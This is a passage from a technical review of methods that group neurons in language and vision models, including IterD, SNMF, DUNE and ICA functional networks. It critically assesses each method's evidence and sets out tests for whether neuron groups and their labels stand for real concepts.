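Yu and colleagues applied ULCMOD to three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, using 8,400 instructions of the kind people give to chatbots. The instructions were divided equally among seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. The researchers left out any instruction that fitted more than one category. They used 7,000 instructions to find the modules, without giving the algorithm the categories, and kept the other 1,400 for testing.

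IterD was compared with five standard clustering methods. K-means assigns each neuron to the nearest of K centres, and mini-batch k-means is a faster version that works on small samples. Agglomerative clustering repeatedly merges clusters, as in NeuroX. Spectral clustering looks for densely linked regions in a graph of similarities. Spectral co-clustering is the closest to ULCMOD in design because it also divides rows and columns together.

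To test whether the modules carry information, Yu and colleagues described each text by K numbers, the average activation of each module's neurons on that text. They then trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to predict the text's category from these numbers. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 15 modules, the results were:

| Method | Average activation ξ | Balance B (millions) | Score L (millions) | Accuracy on new texts |
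|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.797 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 79.1% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.777 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 78.4% |
| Agglomerative | 0.743 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 76.5% |
| Spectral | 0.556 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 71.3% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.566 | 13.6 | 7.7 | 74.9% |
| IterD | 0.870 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 82.4% |

IterD's score L is about seven times that of k-means, almost entirely because its balance is six times higher. Its average activation is only 9% higher. The other methods were not designed to make modules of equal size, so their low scores on a measure that rewards equal size are unsurprising. L is also a poor guide to how informative the modules are. Agglomerative clustering has the lowest L, yet its accuracy is higher than that of spectral co-clustering, which has the second-highest L.

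Accuracy is the fairer comparison, since none of the methods optimises it directly. IterD is more accurate than every other method for all three models, with 5, 10, 15 and 20 modules, and with a second type of classifier, but its lead is mostly small. The 3.3-point lead over k-means in the table amounts to 46 of the 1,400 test texts. For the same model, the lead is 8.8 points with five modules and 2.5 with twenty.

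Neither the paper nor its supplement tests a random division of the neurons, which would be the most informative comparison. Guessing would be right one time in seven, but random groups might do much better. Their averages would be 15 different mixtures of half a million activations, and a classifier may be able to infer a good deal about a text's category from them. Without this control, it is hard to say how much of the 82% depends on having found the right groups.

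Yu and colleagues also present a heatmap in which each module's neurons activate strongly on that module's texts and weakly on those of other modules. They take this as evidence that the modules are separate. But the algorithm forms the modules by maximising exactly those strong activations, so the pattern mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

### What happens as the number of modules grows

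To label a module, Yu and colleagues collected the texts on which its neurons were most active on average and asked a language model what the texts had in common. With five modules, the labels were persona and task instructions, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and algorithmic programming problems. These are plausible subjects or formats, but "short direct queries" may partly result from averaging over each text. The first few tokens make up much of the average in a very short text, so neurons that respond to the start of any text will look especially active there.

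Dividing the neurons into more modules produced narrower labels. The 3-billion-parameter model had a module for algorithmic programming at K = 10 and more specialised ones at K = 20, including code analysis and debugging, and software and system programming. Similarly, modules for creative, formal and professional writing replaced a general writing module. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions in the model.

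The splitting of broad modules into narrower ones may reflect a hierarchy in the model, but the balance score B would produce something similar in any case. With N neurons, M texts and K modules, B is highest when all the modules are the same size, which gives NM/K². Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so with 7,000 texts and 15 modules the maximum is 16.5 million. IterD reaches 15.9 million, which means its modules are almost equal in size. Doubling the number of modules halves the neurons and texts available to each, so a broad module has to break up whether or not the model divides the subject that way. The paper also doesn't report how many neurons in the narrower modules came from the broader one. Measuring that overlap would directly test for a hierarchy, because the method doesn't force modules at K = 20 to fit inside those at K = 10.

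The distribution of each module's neurons over layers is more informative, because the balance score ignores which layer a neuron is in and so is unlikely to explain the differences between modules. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the module for information retrieval and direct queries is concentrated in layers 1 and 2. The module for algorithmic programming peaks at layer 23, and the one for mathematics and physics peaks at layers 15 and 32. One module for non-English text has many neurons in early and late layers and few in between, which fits earlier suggestions that models translate such text into something closer to English and back. These comparisons depend on the modules' labels, which nobody tested on new texts.

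### Broad topics and one module per neuron

When Qwen2.5-7B is divided into 15 modules, each contains about 35,000 neurons and 470 texts. Groups that large can only represent broad topics, and the set-up favours such topics in three ways. Averaging over whole texts removes differences between tokens, the balance score discourages small modules, and the texts came in seven categories of equal size. A set of six neurons like the one Shilov and colleagues found for vowels after "an" would be indistinguishable within one of these modules.

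Yu and colleagues also did not test whether switching off a module's neurons impairs the matching ability. Zhang and colleagues did a rougher version of this test using noise. The classifier, like any probe, can't show whether the model uses a module. The paper and supplement do not report what happens when parts of the method are removed. Running IterD without the balance score, or with a weaker version of it, would show whether the modules reflect the model or the demand for equal sizes.

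Assigning each neuron to a single module is a deliberate simplification. Yu and colleagues describe it as a way to identify each neuron's primary function. The neuron's activations can then show which other modules it takes part in. The simplification leaves out more when fewer neurons have one clearly dominant function. Zhang and colleagues found that the neurons specialised for facts and those specialised for language tasks overlapped far more in trained models than in untrained ones.

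## Neurons that belong to more than one group

Putting each neuron in the group for its primary function works only if every neuron has a primary function. If a neuron takes part equally in several functions, any division into separate groups is arbitrary, and this can happen with only three neurons.

### Three concepts in three neurons

Suppose concept A activates neurons 1 and 2, concept B activates neurons 2 and 3, and concept C activates neurons 1 and 3. Each concept is present on 10% of inputs, always alone, and the other 70% of inputs activate none of the neurons. Every neuron is then active on 20% of inputs and every pair on 10%, so each pair has a correlation of

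(0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.375.

The three correlations are equal, so they give a clustering algorithm no basis for joining one pair rather than another. At its default threshold of 0.5, NeuroX would leave all three neurons separate, because the distance between any two is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. At the threshold of 0.7 that Dalvi and colleagues used, it would merge all three. No threshold would produce the three pairs as separate groups, because the pairs overlap.

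Different situations can produce the same pairwise scores, so changing the similarity measure would not help. Suppose instead that a single concept activates all three neurons on 10% of inputs, and that each neuron is also active by itself on another 10%. Every neuron is still active on 20% of inputs and every pair on 10%, but now all three neurons belong in one group. A method has to use the whole pattern of activity on each input to tell the two cases apart.

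Matrix factorization lets a neuron belong to more than one group. It describes the activations with a set of parts, each a list of neurons with weights, and gives the amount of each part in every input. Using the three pairs as parts reproduces the activations in the example exactly, with one part for each concept in an input. Using each neuron as its own part also reproduces them exactly, but an input with concept A then contains two parts, neuron 1 and neuron 2.

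The description with pairs and the one with single neurons both use three parts and fit the activations without error. Choosing the pairs requires a preference for few active parts per input, whereas a preference for few neurons per part would favor the single neurons. The activations alone can't justify preferring few active parts per input. That preference rests on the assumption that an input usually contains few of the things a network can represent.

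### Splitting one neuron's inputs

A simpler remedy is to take one neuron at a time and check which other neurons in the layer are active with it. Neuron 1 is active with neuron 2 on inputs containing concept A, and with neuron 3 on inputs containing concept C. Clustering the inputs that activate neuron 1 by the whole layer's activations would therefore separate A from C.

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, did this for a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3, using 130 images from each ImageNet class. They averaged the activation map of each of the layer's 2,048 neurons to get one number per neuron for each image. For a chosen neuron, they took the 100 images that activate it most and computed the Euclidean distance between each pair. They used agglomerative clustering with a distance cutoff of 15 to find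 the number of clusters, then ran k-means with that number. They discarded images that fitted their cluster poorly and dropped any cluster with fewer than five images.

The images for neuron 35 formed three clusters. One contained apples and another sports scenes. The third, with only three images of a net-like pattern, was too small to keep. The other two clusters contained 52 of the 100 images, so the labels "apples" and "sports" leave out nearly half of the neuron's strongest inputs.

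The cutoff determines how many meanings a neuron appears to have. Apples and sports scenes stay separate up to a cutoff of about 28. Neuron 1 of the same layer responds to underwater scenes. At a cutoff of 15, its images of scuba divers are in a separate cluster from those of coral and similar scenes, but the two clusters merge at about 17. O'Mahony and colleagues see the adjustable cutoff as an advantage because users can choose how finely to separate concepts. They also found that most of the neurons they analysed in this layer were polysemantic to some degree, but this result also depends on the cutoff. The distance at which two clusters merge is more informative than the number of clusters, since it shows that apples and sports are much further apart than divers and coral.

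The earlier steps only sort images into clusters. In the last step, O'Mahony and colleagues compute a new direction for each cluster by averaging the layer's activations over its images and scaling the result to length one. They call this direction a concept vector, and it can have a nonzero entry for every neuron in the layer. Someone who wanted groups of neurons instead could skip this step and list the neurons that are unusually active in each cluster, which would give overlapping groups.

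To test the concept vectors, O'Mahony and colleagues showed eight people, three of them experts, the images that match the vectors most strongly. They used vectors from the layer's first eight neurons to avoid cherry-picking. In four questions, participants had to pick out the image that belonged to a different vector, and everyone answered all four correctly. Participants also agreed with proposed labels 97% of the time. The only dissenter, an expert, preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". These are good results, but the study was small, with 32 answers to each kind of question. They show that the images for a vector have a common theme, but not that the network uses the vector.

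### Splitting by what drives the neuron

Inputs can also be sorted by how they activate a neuron. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, represents an input by multiplying each entry of the incoming vector h by the neuron's weight for that entry:

e = (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, …).

The neuron computes its activation from the sum of these products. Suppose w = (1, 1, 0). The inputs h = (3, 0, 5) and h = (0, 3, 5) both give a sum of 3, so the neuron responds equally to them. Their products are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), which have a cosine similarity of zero, so clustering would separate the two inputs. The third entry of h is large in both inputs, but its product is zero because its weight is zero.

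Foote applied the method to GPT-2 small with 10,000 texts from the web. For each neuron, Foote kept up to 100 examples that raised its activation to at least 75% of its known maximum, and merged clusters up to a cosine distance of 0.5. One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron had one common behaviour and one about fifty times rarer, which someone reading only a few examples would probably miss.

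Clustering the products instead of h reduced the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the median distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. Tighter clusters are not necessarily more accurate, and Foote's evidence that they contain fewer mistakes is anecdotal. The clusters may also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, because in a transformer h comes from the residual stream, and rotating its axes would change the products.

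Foote's method sorts inputs without adding any directions to the network. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of product but then turns each cluster into a new unit. Its main experiment splits units in a layer of DINOv2, an image model, that turns 3,072 inputs into 768 outputs. Those sizes indicate that the inputs are MLP neurons and the split units are coordinates of the MLP's output. Each entry of the product then belongs to a neuron, so arbitrary coordinates no longer affect how the method compares inputs.

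For each output unit, Bağcı and colleagues collect the image regions that activate it most and scale every product vector to the same length. They then cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters, determines how many there are, and leaves out unclear cases. The average of each cluster shows which neurons drive the unit when the cluster's concept is present.

The next step divides the unit's weights among subunits, one for each cluster. If a neuron matters clearly more in one profile than in the others, that profile's subunit gets the whole weight. If several profiles stand out, their subunits share the weight, and if none does, all subunits get an equal share. Suppose the weights are (2, 3, 1), the profile for dogs is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and the profile for violins is (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). The dog subunit gets the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the violin subunit gets (0, 3,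 0.5). These add up to the original weights, so the subunits' outputs add up to the original output on every input, including inputs not used in the clustering.

The divided weights are new directions, although they come from splitting the network's own weights. Bağcı and colleagues compared them with several alternatives on DINOv2:

| Units | Similarity of a unit's top images | Correlation with its best single concept | Variance preserved | Classification accuracy |
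|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original outputs | 36.2% | 0.10 | 100% | 84.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9% | 0.34 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9% | 0.32 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6% | 0.33 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Semi-nonnegative factorization | 51.2% | 0.26 | 57.2% | 78.3% |

Even a random division of the weights would get a perfect score for preserved variance, so the evidence that the subunits are clearer than the original units comes from the first two columns. The subunits are still far from having a single exact meaning, since a correlation of 0.34 means that the best concept explains only about 12% of the variance in a typical subunit's activation.

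Three AI judges also compared pairs of image grids and chose the more coherent one. For DINOv2, they chose factorization's grid in 78% of its comparisons, DUNE's in 67% and the original units' in 43%. For another vision transformer, they chose DUNE's grid in 79% and factorization's in 47%, so the ranking depends on the model.

In a separate test on a model that writes captions, Bağcı and colleagues suppressed subunits associated with an object. This removed the object from the captions while preserving more mentions of other objects than the same intervention on the original units or on four SAEs.

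When each unit is split separately, subunits from different units may represent the same concept, as Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge. Forming neuron groups would still require joining these subunits, as Cao and colleagues do in *NeurFlow*.

### Factorizing a whole layer

Matrix factorization can find overlapping groups of neurons in a whole layer at once. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025; published at ACL 2026) uses semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) to do this.

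They record the activations of one MLP layer in a matrix A, with a row for each of d neurons and a column for each of n tokens, and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY.

Z has d rows and k columns. Each column is a feature and gives every neuron a weight. Y has k rows and n columns, and its entries show how much of each feature is present on each token. (Z plays the part that D had in the earlier formula for learned dictionaries, a ≈ Dz.)

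Z must allow negative entries because gated neurons have negative activations, but every entry of Y is zero or positive. The algorithm can therefore add features together but can't subtract them, so it can't represent English as the negative of a French feature. Y also links each feature to the tokens on which it is strongest, and those tokens are used to label it.

Starting from random numbers, the algorithm tries to reduce the sum of the squared differences between A and ZY. It alternates between two updates:

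1. With Y fixed, compute Z = AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹. This is the least-squares solution, with a small constant λ that keeps the calculation stable.
2. With Z fixed, multiply each entry of Y by a factor that reduces the error. The factor is never negative, so Y stays nonnegative.

Shafran and colleagues make the features sparse by keeping only the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values in each column of Z at every training step and setting the rest to zero. A feature in Llama 3.1 8B therefore contains about 143 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. For GPT-2 small, which has narrower layers, they keep 5%.

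This limits the number of neurons in a feature, not the number of features present on a token. In the three-neuron example, this limit would give no reason to prefer the pairs, and setting it to one neuron per feature would exclude them. In a real layer, the algorithm groups neurons mainly because it has so few features. With k = 100, features made of single neurons could reproduce only 100 of Llama's 14,336 rows, so the algorithm reduces the error further by combining neurons that are active together.

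### Concept detection

Shafran and colleagues fitted the factorization to only 200 sentences. They chose 20 concepts at random from a public collection of SAE features and had a language model write ten sentences for each. They fitted between 100 and 400 features to layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

To test whether a feature represents a concept, GPT-4o-mini described what its strongest tokens had in common. For each description, the researchers generated five new sentences that express the concept and five on an unrelated topic. They took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations in each sentence, averaged it over each set of five, and computed

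score = log(average for concept sentences / average for unrelated sentences).

More than 75% of the features had positive scores across the layers and models tested. In Llama, average scores for k = 100 ranged from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first. If the logarithm is natural, these averages correspond to typical ratios of about 1.6 and 20. GPT-2 also had comparatively high scores in its first layer.

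The features generally did as well as or better than features from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, two public collections of SAEs. They also did better than SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained with the same number of features on the same 200 sentences. This second comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage because they usually train on far more text. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs and selected the best versions, but found that the small dataset made training unstable.

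The comparison with public SAEs has a different weakness. SNMF extracted its features from sentences written to illustrate particular concepts, while the public SAEs learned theirs from large amounts of ordinary text, so SNMF's features may be easier to describe for that reason alone. The contrasting sentences, on unrelated topics, are also easy to tell apart from those about the concept.

### Steering

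For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues added a feature to the model's activations while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths in each direction and generated eight continuations at each setting, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was, both from 0 to 2. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best setting, so a feature scores poorly if its continuations fail on either rating.

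SNMF was compared with SAEs and difference-in-means. Difference-in-means averages a layer's representations over 72 sentences that express a concept, does the same for 72 neutral sentences, and subtracts one average from the other. Unlike SNMF, it requires a researcher to name the concept first.

SNMF did better than the SAEs in every layer tested in Llama and Gemma, and it often matched or exceeded difference-in-means. Its scores were still low. Out of a possible 2, its average in Llama was 0.10 in layer 0, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in layer 31. A typical feature therefore pushes the text only weakly towards its concept, or makes the text less fluent in doing so. The scores also depend on an AI judge, although its ratings correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on 50 examples.

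Steering worked best when each feature was limited to 1% of the neurons. In layer 23, the average score fell from 0.45 with 1% to 0.41 with 5% and 0.34 with 10%, and 1% was also best in the other layers. This supports the idea that a fairly small group of neurons produces most of the effect. Shafran and colleagues also describe 1% as optimal for concept detection, but 10% gave a slightly higher average in four of the six layers.

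### Neurons shared by the days of the week

In the three-neuron example, every neuron is part of two concepts. Shafran and colleagues found a larger case of this when they fitted SNMF to 200 sentences about dates and times and compared the strongest neurons of different features. The features for the seven days of the week shared a set of neurons, and each also had some of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other five days.

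They then amplified these neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the model's score for each day as the next word. The model converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

| Neurons amplified | Change for the same day | Average change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the Monday feature | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Only in the Tuesday feature | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Only in the Wednesday feature | +2.5 | −3.1 |
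| Only in the Thursday feature | +4.5 | −0.6 |
| Only in the Friday feature | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| Only in the Saturday feature | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Only in the Sunday feature | +2.6 | −1.2 |

Amplifying the shared neurons instead raised all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. A model could produce "Thursday" by combining neurons shared by all days of the week with neurons specific to Thursday. Some exclusive neurons work mainly by suppressing the other days, as in the Tuesday feature.

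The experiment is convincing because the seven sets of exclusive neurons act as controls for one another. Amplifying each set favours that set's day, which would not happen if amplifying any weekday neurons had the same general effect. A method that puts each neuron in only one group would have to assign the shared neurons to a single day or separate them from all seven.

Shafran and colleagues looked for the same structure more widely by applying SNMF again to the features it had found. This produces fewer, broader features, such as one for programming that covers JavaScript and Python. They tested 93 broad features in Llama and 67 in Gemma by amplifying each one and listing the 50 tokens whose logits rose most. On average, these lists contained 46% of the tokens that the narrower features promoted most in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for features paired at random.

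They conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the model and not an artefact of the method. The comparison with random pairs doesn't establish this, because the second factorization constructs the broad features from the narrow ones. A broad feature therefore resembles a mixture of its narrower features and should promote many of the same tokens even if the hierarchy isn't a property of the model. A better control would be to mix unrelated features in the same proportions and measure how many of their tokens the mixture promotes.

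### Functional networks, as in brain imaging

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they look for regions of the brain that repeatedly become active together, since one region can take part in several such networks. A standard tool is independent component analysis, or ICA. It treats the measured signals X as mixtures of hidden sources S,

X = AS,

and looks for sources that are as statistically independent as possible. In the three-neuron example, any two neurons have a correlation of 0.375, while any two concepts have a correlation of only −0.11 because they never occur together. The concepts are closer to independent, so ICA would favour them over the single neurons.

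In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. ICA gives every unit a weight in every functional network, and a threshold then leaves a short list of units for each network. The same unit can appear in more than one list. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of each MLP layer's output (9,216 across all layers of GPT-2), so the results apply to MLP neurons only by analogy.

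Liu and colleagues tested whether the networks recur. They extracted ten networks from 100 texts as templates, then ran ICA separately on each of 100 other texts and counted the networks whose Jaccard overlap with a template was above 0.2. They did this for news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, which gives 40 counts per model. In GPT-2, one count was zero and the highest was 208. In Qwen, 23 were zero. In ChatGLM, 34 were zero and the highest was 8.

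Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks per text are too few to match the templates. Larger models may instead have no stable networks of this kind, which would explain the results equally well. Running the same analysis with more networks on longer texts could help distinguish these explanations.

They also tested whether the models depend on the networks. A version of GPT-2 they had trained to classify news articles was correct 86.1% of the time. Masking one network of 36 units reduced its accuracy to 57.5%, while masking another with 72 units left it at 84.7%. Masking about 1,400 random units, 15% of the total, left it at 84.9%. The effects clearly depend on which units are masked, but random units are a weak control. If ICA tends to select units with unusually large activations, removing those units could damage the model even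 if they did not work together. Masking random groups of units with similarly large activations would test this.

In Qwen, masking the units of ten networks reduced accuracy to zero on several tasks with only two or three possible answers. Guessing would do much better, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. This shows that the units are important for producing text, but not what any one network does.

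Other researchers have put such networks to practical use. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses them to decide which neurons to keep when making a model smaller. It finds them with a spatial version of ICA, which looks for patterns that are independent across neurons rather than across inputs. *FNF* (2026) compares functional networks to determine whether two language models belong to the same family. Both uses need networks that are reproducible or important, but neither requires knowing what a network represents.

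Shafran and colleagues left ICA out of their steering comparison because earlier studies had found it did worse than SAEs in similar tests.

### Fitted weights and the neuron basis

SNMF is a learned dictionary as defined at the beginning, and the product ZY leaves some of the activity unexplained. The features it finds depend on the sentences used, the number of features chosen and the random starting values. Shafran and colleagues found that three ways of choosing the starting values gave similar scores, but similar scores don't guarantee the same features.

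However, 99% of the weights in an SNMF feature are zero, so a researcher can list the neurons involved and switch them off in the original network. Adding a feature to the activations changes the layer's output by a weighted sum of those neurons' existing output vectors. Features from an SAE trained on the residual stream are not tied to particular neurons in this way. Features from an SAE trained on MLP activations are, but the usual training doesn't keep the number of neurons in each feature small. SNMF therefore lies between neuron groups and ordinary dictionaries. It is closer to neuron groups when the lists are short, though few people could interpret a list of 143 weighted neurons without help.

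How much this matters depends on whether the fitted weights are necessary. If a feature steers the model equally well when all its neurons have the same weight, apart from their signs, the factorization was only a way of finding a neuron group. If steering fails with equal weights, the feature's meaning depends on the particular weights, and a list of its neurons doesn't capture it. In the weekday experiment, the researchers chose neurons by which features shared them, so the result shows that membership alone carries a good deal of information. Repeating the steering test with equal weights would show how far this holds for other features.

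## Testing whether a group stands for a concept

Whatever method forms a group, people usually name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A name such as "cows" can fit those inputs and still be wrong. Cows and grass may appear together so often that the group includes neurons for both. The group's weaker activations may have nothing to do with cows, or a random set of neurons might have looked just as convincing.

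Each of these worries calls for a different test. The tests check whether a group's neurons share a meaning, whether the group makes the meaning of a single neuron clearer, and whether the model uses the group.

| Worry | Test | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts usually appear together | Inputs that separate them | Shared meaning |
| The label fits only the strongest activations | Predicting activations on held-out inputs | Shared meaning |
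| The label depends on the inputs chosen | Resampled inputs, or another dataset | Shared meaning |
| A neuron in the group stays ambiguous | Predicting its current meaning from the other members | Clearer meaning |
| Any group would score as well | Random groups of the same size and layer | Whichever one the score measures |
| Such groups exist without training | The same procedure on an untrained network | Whichever one the score measures |
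| The group has no effect on the output | Ablation | Use by the model |

### Cows and grass

Suppose a probing dataset has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show cows, 200 show grass and 90 show both. One neuron responds to every cow and nothing else, and another to all grass and nothing else. Their correlation is 0.58, so NeuroX would merge them at its default threshold. The group's top images would show cows in fields, and a person might label it "cows". If only 20 photographs showed both, the number expected by chance, the correlation would be zero and NeuroX would not merge the neurons, even though the network is the same.

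Testing the label on more photographs from the same source would not reveal the mistake, because most of them would still show cows standing on grass. The test needs pictures of cows on beaches and pictures of meadows without cows. If the group stands for cows, all its neurons should respond to the beach pictures and not to the meadows. If some neurons respond only to the beach pictures and others only to the meadows, the group contains two concepts. If every neuron responds only when a cow and grass appear together, "cow on grass" may be a concept that the network uses.

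Such mistakes could be serious in medicine. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that is labeled as detecting cloudy areas in the lungs but really responds to one hospital's markings. If sicker patients went to that hospital, the label would look right on every X-ray in the collection.

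With text, researchers can write the inputs they need. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They controlled how often a pair of values, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together in the training sentences, then tested on 1,007 sentences in which the properties were unrelated. They studied sparse autoencoders and probes that read the residual stream of two language models, so their results apply to neuron groups only by analogy.

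Linear probes recovered the properties about equally well when the correlation between the paired values was at most 0.5, but did worse at higher correlations. One type of sparse autoencoder, which learns from differences between activations for pairs of sentences, performed consistently even at a correlation of 1.

Correlated properties in the text are probably a bigger problem for clustering neurons by co-activation than for probing. A probe is trained on labels, so a moderate number of negative sentences about science can teach it to distinguish science from positive sentiment. A clustering algorithm has no labels and groups neurons because their activations correlate, even if that correlation comes from the text. Researchers could test groups with the same design by clustering once on text where two properties occur together and again on text where they don't. A group that appears only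 in the first case probably reflects the correlation in the text.

### Beyond the strongest activations

Suppose a group of neurons in a language model is active on 1,000 texts in a large collection, and the 20 that activate it most are all about football. Someone reads only those 20 and labels the group "football". The collection has 400 texts about football, and the group is active on 300 of them. The label therefore fits all 20 of the top texts but only 30% of all the texts that activate the group, a share called the label's precision. Its recall is the share of football texts that activate the group, here 75%. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.43.

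Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied this kind of two-sided test to the descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts its description referred to, and only on those. Even the descriptions with the best scores in the original project had high error rates. Interventions also gave little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the descriptions implied. These descriptions came from an early automated method, but descriptions from newer methods need to pass the same kind of test.

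The test should use held-out inputs, which played no part in forming the group or writing its label, and should include near misses. If the test compared texts about football only with texts about cookery, it would be easy to mistake a group that responds to sport in general for a football group. Including texts about rugby would expose the error.

A group needs some checks that a single neuron doesn't. Researchers usually test the group's average activation, and a label may predict that average well because it fits only two very active neurons out of twenty. Scoring each neuron separately would show whether the label also fits the other eighteen. It would also show whether the group matches the concept better than its best single neuron does. If it doesn't, a reader could use that neuron instead of the group.

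Checking whether a group clarifies the meaning of a mixed neuron requires a different test. A researcher takes new images that activate the cat-and-car neuron and tries to predict from the other members of the group whether each image shows a cat or a car. The researcher then repeats this with random neurons from the same layer, since a classifier may be able to tell cats from cars using almost any twenty of them. The group makes the meaning clearer if its members give better predictions than the random neurons, or if a person can tell cats from cars just by reading the members' labels.

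### Labels that change with the inputs

Automated methods often label a neuron by comparing it with a list of concepts and choosing the best match on the probing dataset. With a long enough list, some concept will match well by luck. Yan and colleagues compare this to training a model, where the version that does best on the training data usually does somewhat worse on new data.

The comparison lets them borrow a result from statistics. Suppose the measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. With n randomly drawn inputs and a list of |C| concepts, all the measured similarities are within

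r = √[ln(2|C| / δ) / (2n)]

of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and a δ of 5%, r is 0.023. The chosen concept is then at most 0.046 worse than the best one on the list.

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts, though. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a neuron that is never active matches it with 99.9% accuracy. Other measures avoid this problem but require more data. For the intersection-over-union score used in *Network Dissection*, only inputs on which the neuron is active or the concept is present count towards n. If there are 500 of these, r rises to 0.10. AUROC is the probability that an input with the concept activates the neuron more than an input without it. Its formula multiplies n by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of inputs that contain the concept. When only ten of the 10,000 images contain the concept,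 r is 0.73, which guarantees almost nothing. These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors will usually be smaller.

Yan and colleagues also used the bootstrap to measure how much labels change in practice. They made 100 new versions of the probing dataset, each the same size as the original, by drawing images from it at random and allowing repeats. They then relabelled the neurons with each version, using either *Network Dissection* or CLIP-Dissect, which chooses labels with a model trained on images and text.

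| Network | Network Dissection: runs that gave the commonest label | Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect: runs that gave the commonest label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.1 | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.3 | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 7.0 | 53.7% | 5.6 |

In ConvNeXt-Base, a neuron's most common label from Network Dissection appeared, on average, in only about a quarter of the runs, which a single run would not reveal. Some label changes matter less than others because the labels are related. In a separate comparison, CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", depending on how many images it used. It gave another neuron the less closely related labels "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture".

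A stable label can still be wrong. Every resampled version of the cow photographs would show most of the cows on grass, so the same wrong label could come back every time. The bootstrap measures how much a label depends on which images were drawn from a source. Measuring how much it depends on the source itself requires images from a different source. Yan and colleagues also build sets of possible labels that contain the right one with a guaranteed probability. The guarantee holds only if the right concept is on the list of candidate concepts and matches the neuron better than every other concept by some margin.

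Researchers have resampled the dataset to test whether the labels of single neurons are stable, and the same procedure works for any number computed from activations, including the average activation of a group. With groups, a new sample can also change which neurons belong to them. A full test would therefore form the groups again on each resampled dataset and measure how much their membership overlaps. Researchers who keep the groups fixed and resample only to test the labels will miss changes in membership.

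### Important groups and ordinary ones

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues compared groups of neurons with random groups more systematically than most later studies. They studied six image classifiers, from small networks that read handwritten digits to VGGs and ResNets trained on ImageNet.

They linked the neurons of each network into a graph in two ways. In the first, the strength of the link between two neurons in neighbouring layers was the absolute value of the weight between them. In the second, it was the square of the neurons' Spearman correlation, which is a Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of activations. They recorded activations before the ReLU, because how far a neuron is below zero may also carry information. They then used spectral clustering to divide the neurons into groups, and studied the part of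 each group in each layer separately.

For every group, Hod and colleagues drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They called a group important if removing it reduced the network's accuracy on test images that had played no part in the clustering. They measured coherence, meaning how consistently the neurons in a group respond to the same features, in three ways:

- They compared the damage to different classes. If removing a group hurts recognition of dogs and nothing else, the gap between the most and least affected classes is large.
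- They generated an image designed to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. If the neurons detect related things, a single image should be able to drive them all.
- They checked how confidently the network assigned this generated image to a class.

To combine the results, they gave each group a value p for its rank among the 20, close to 0 if it beat all the random groups and close to 1 if it lost to them all. They then computed

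F = −(1/n) Σ ln p

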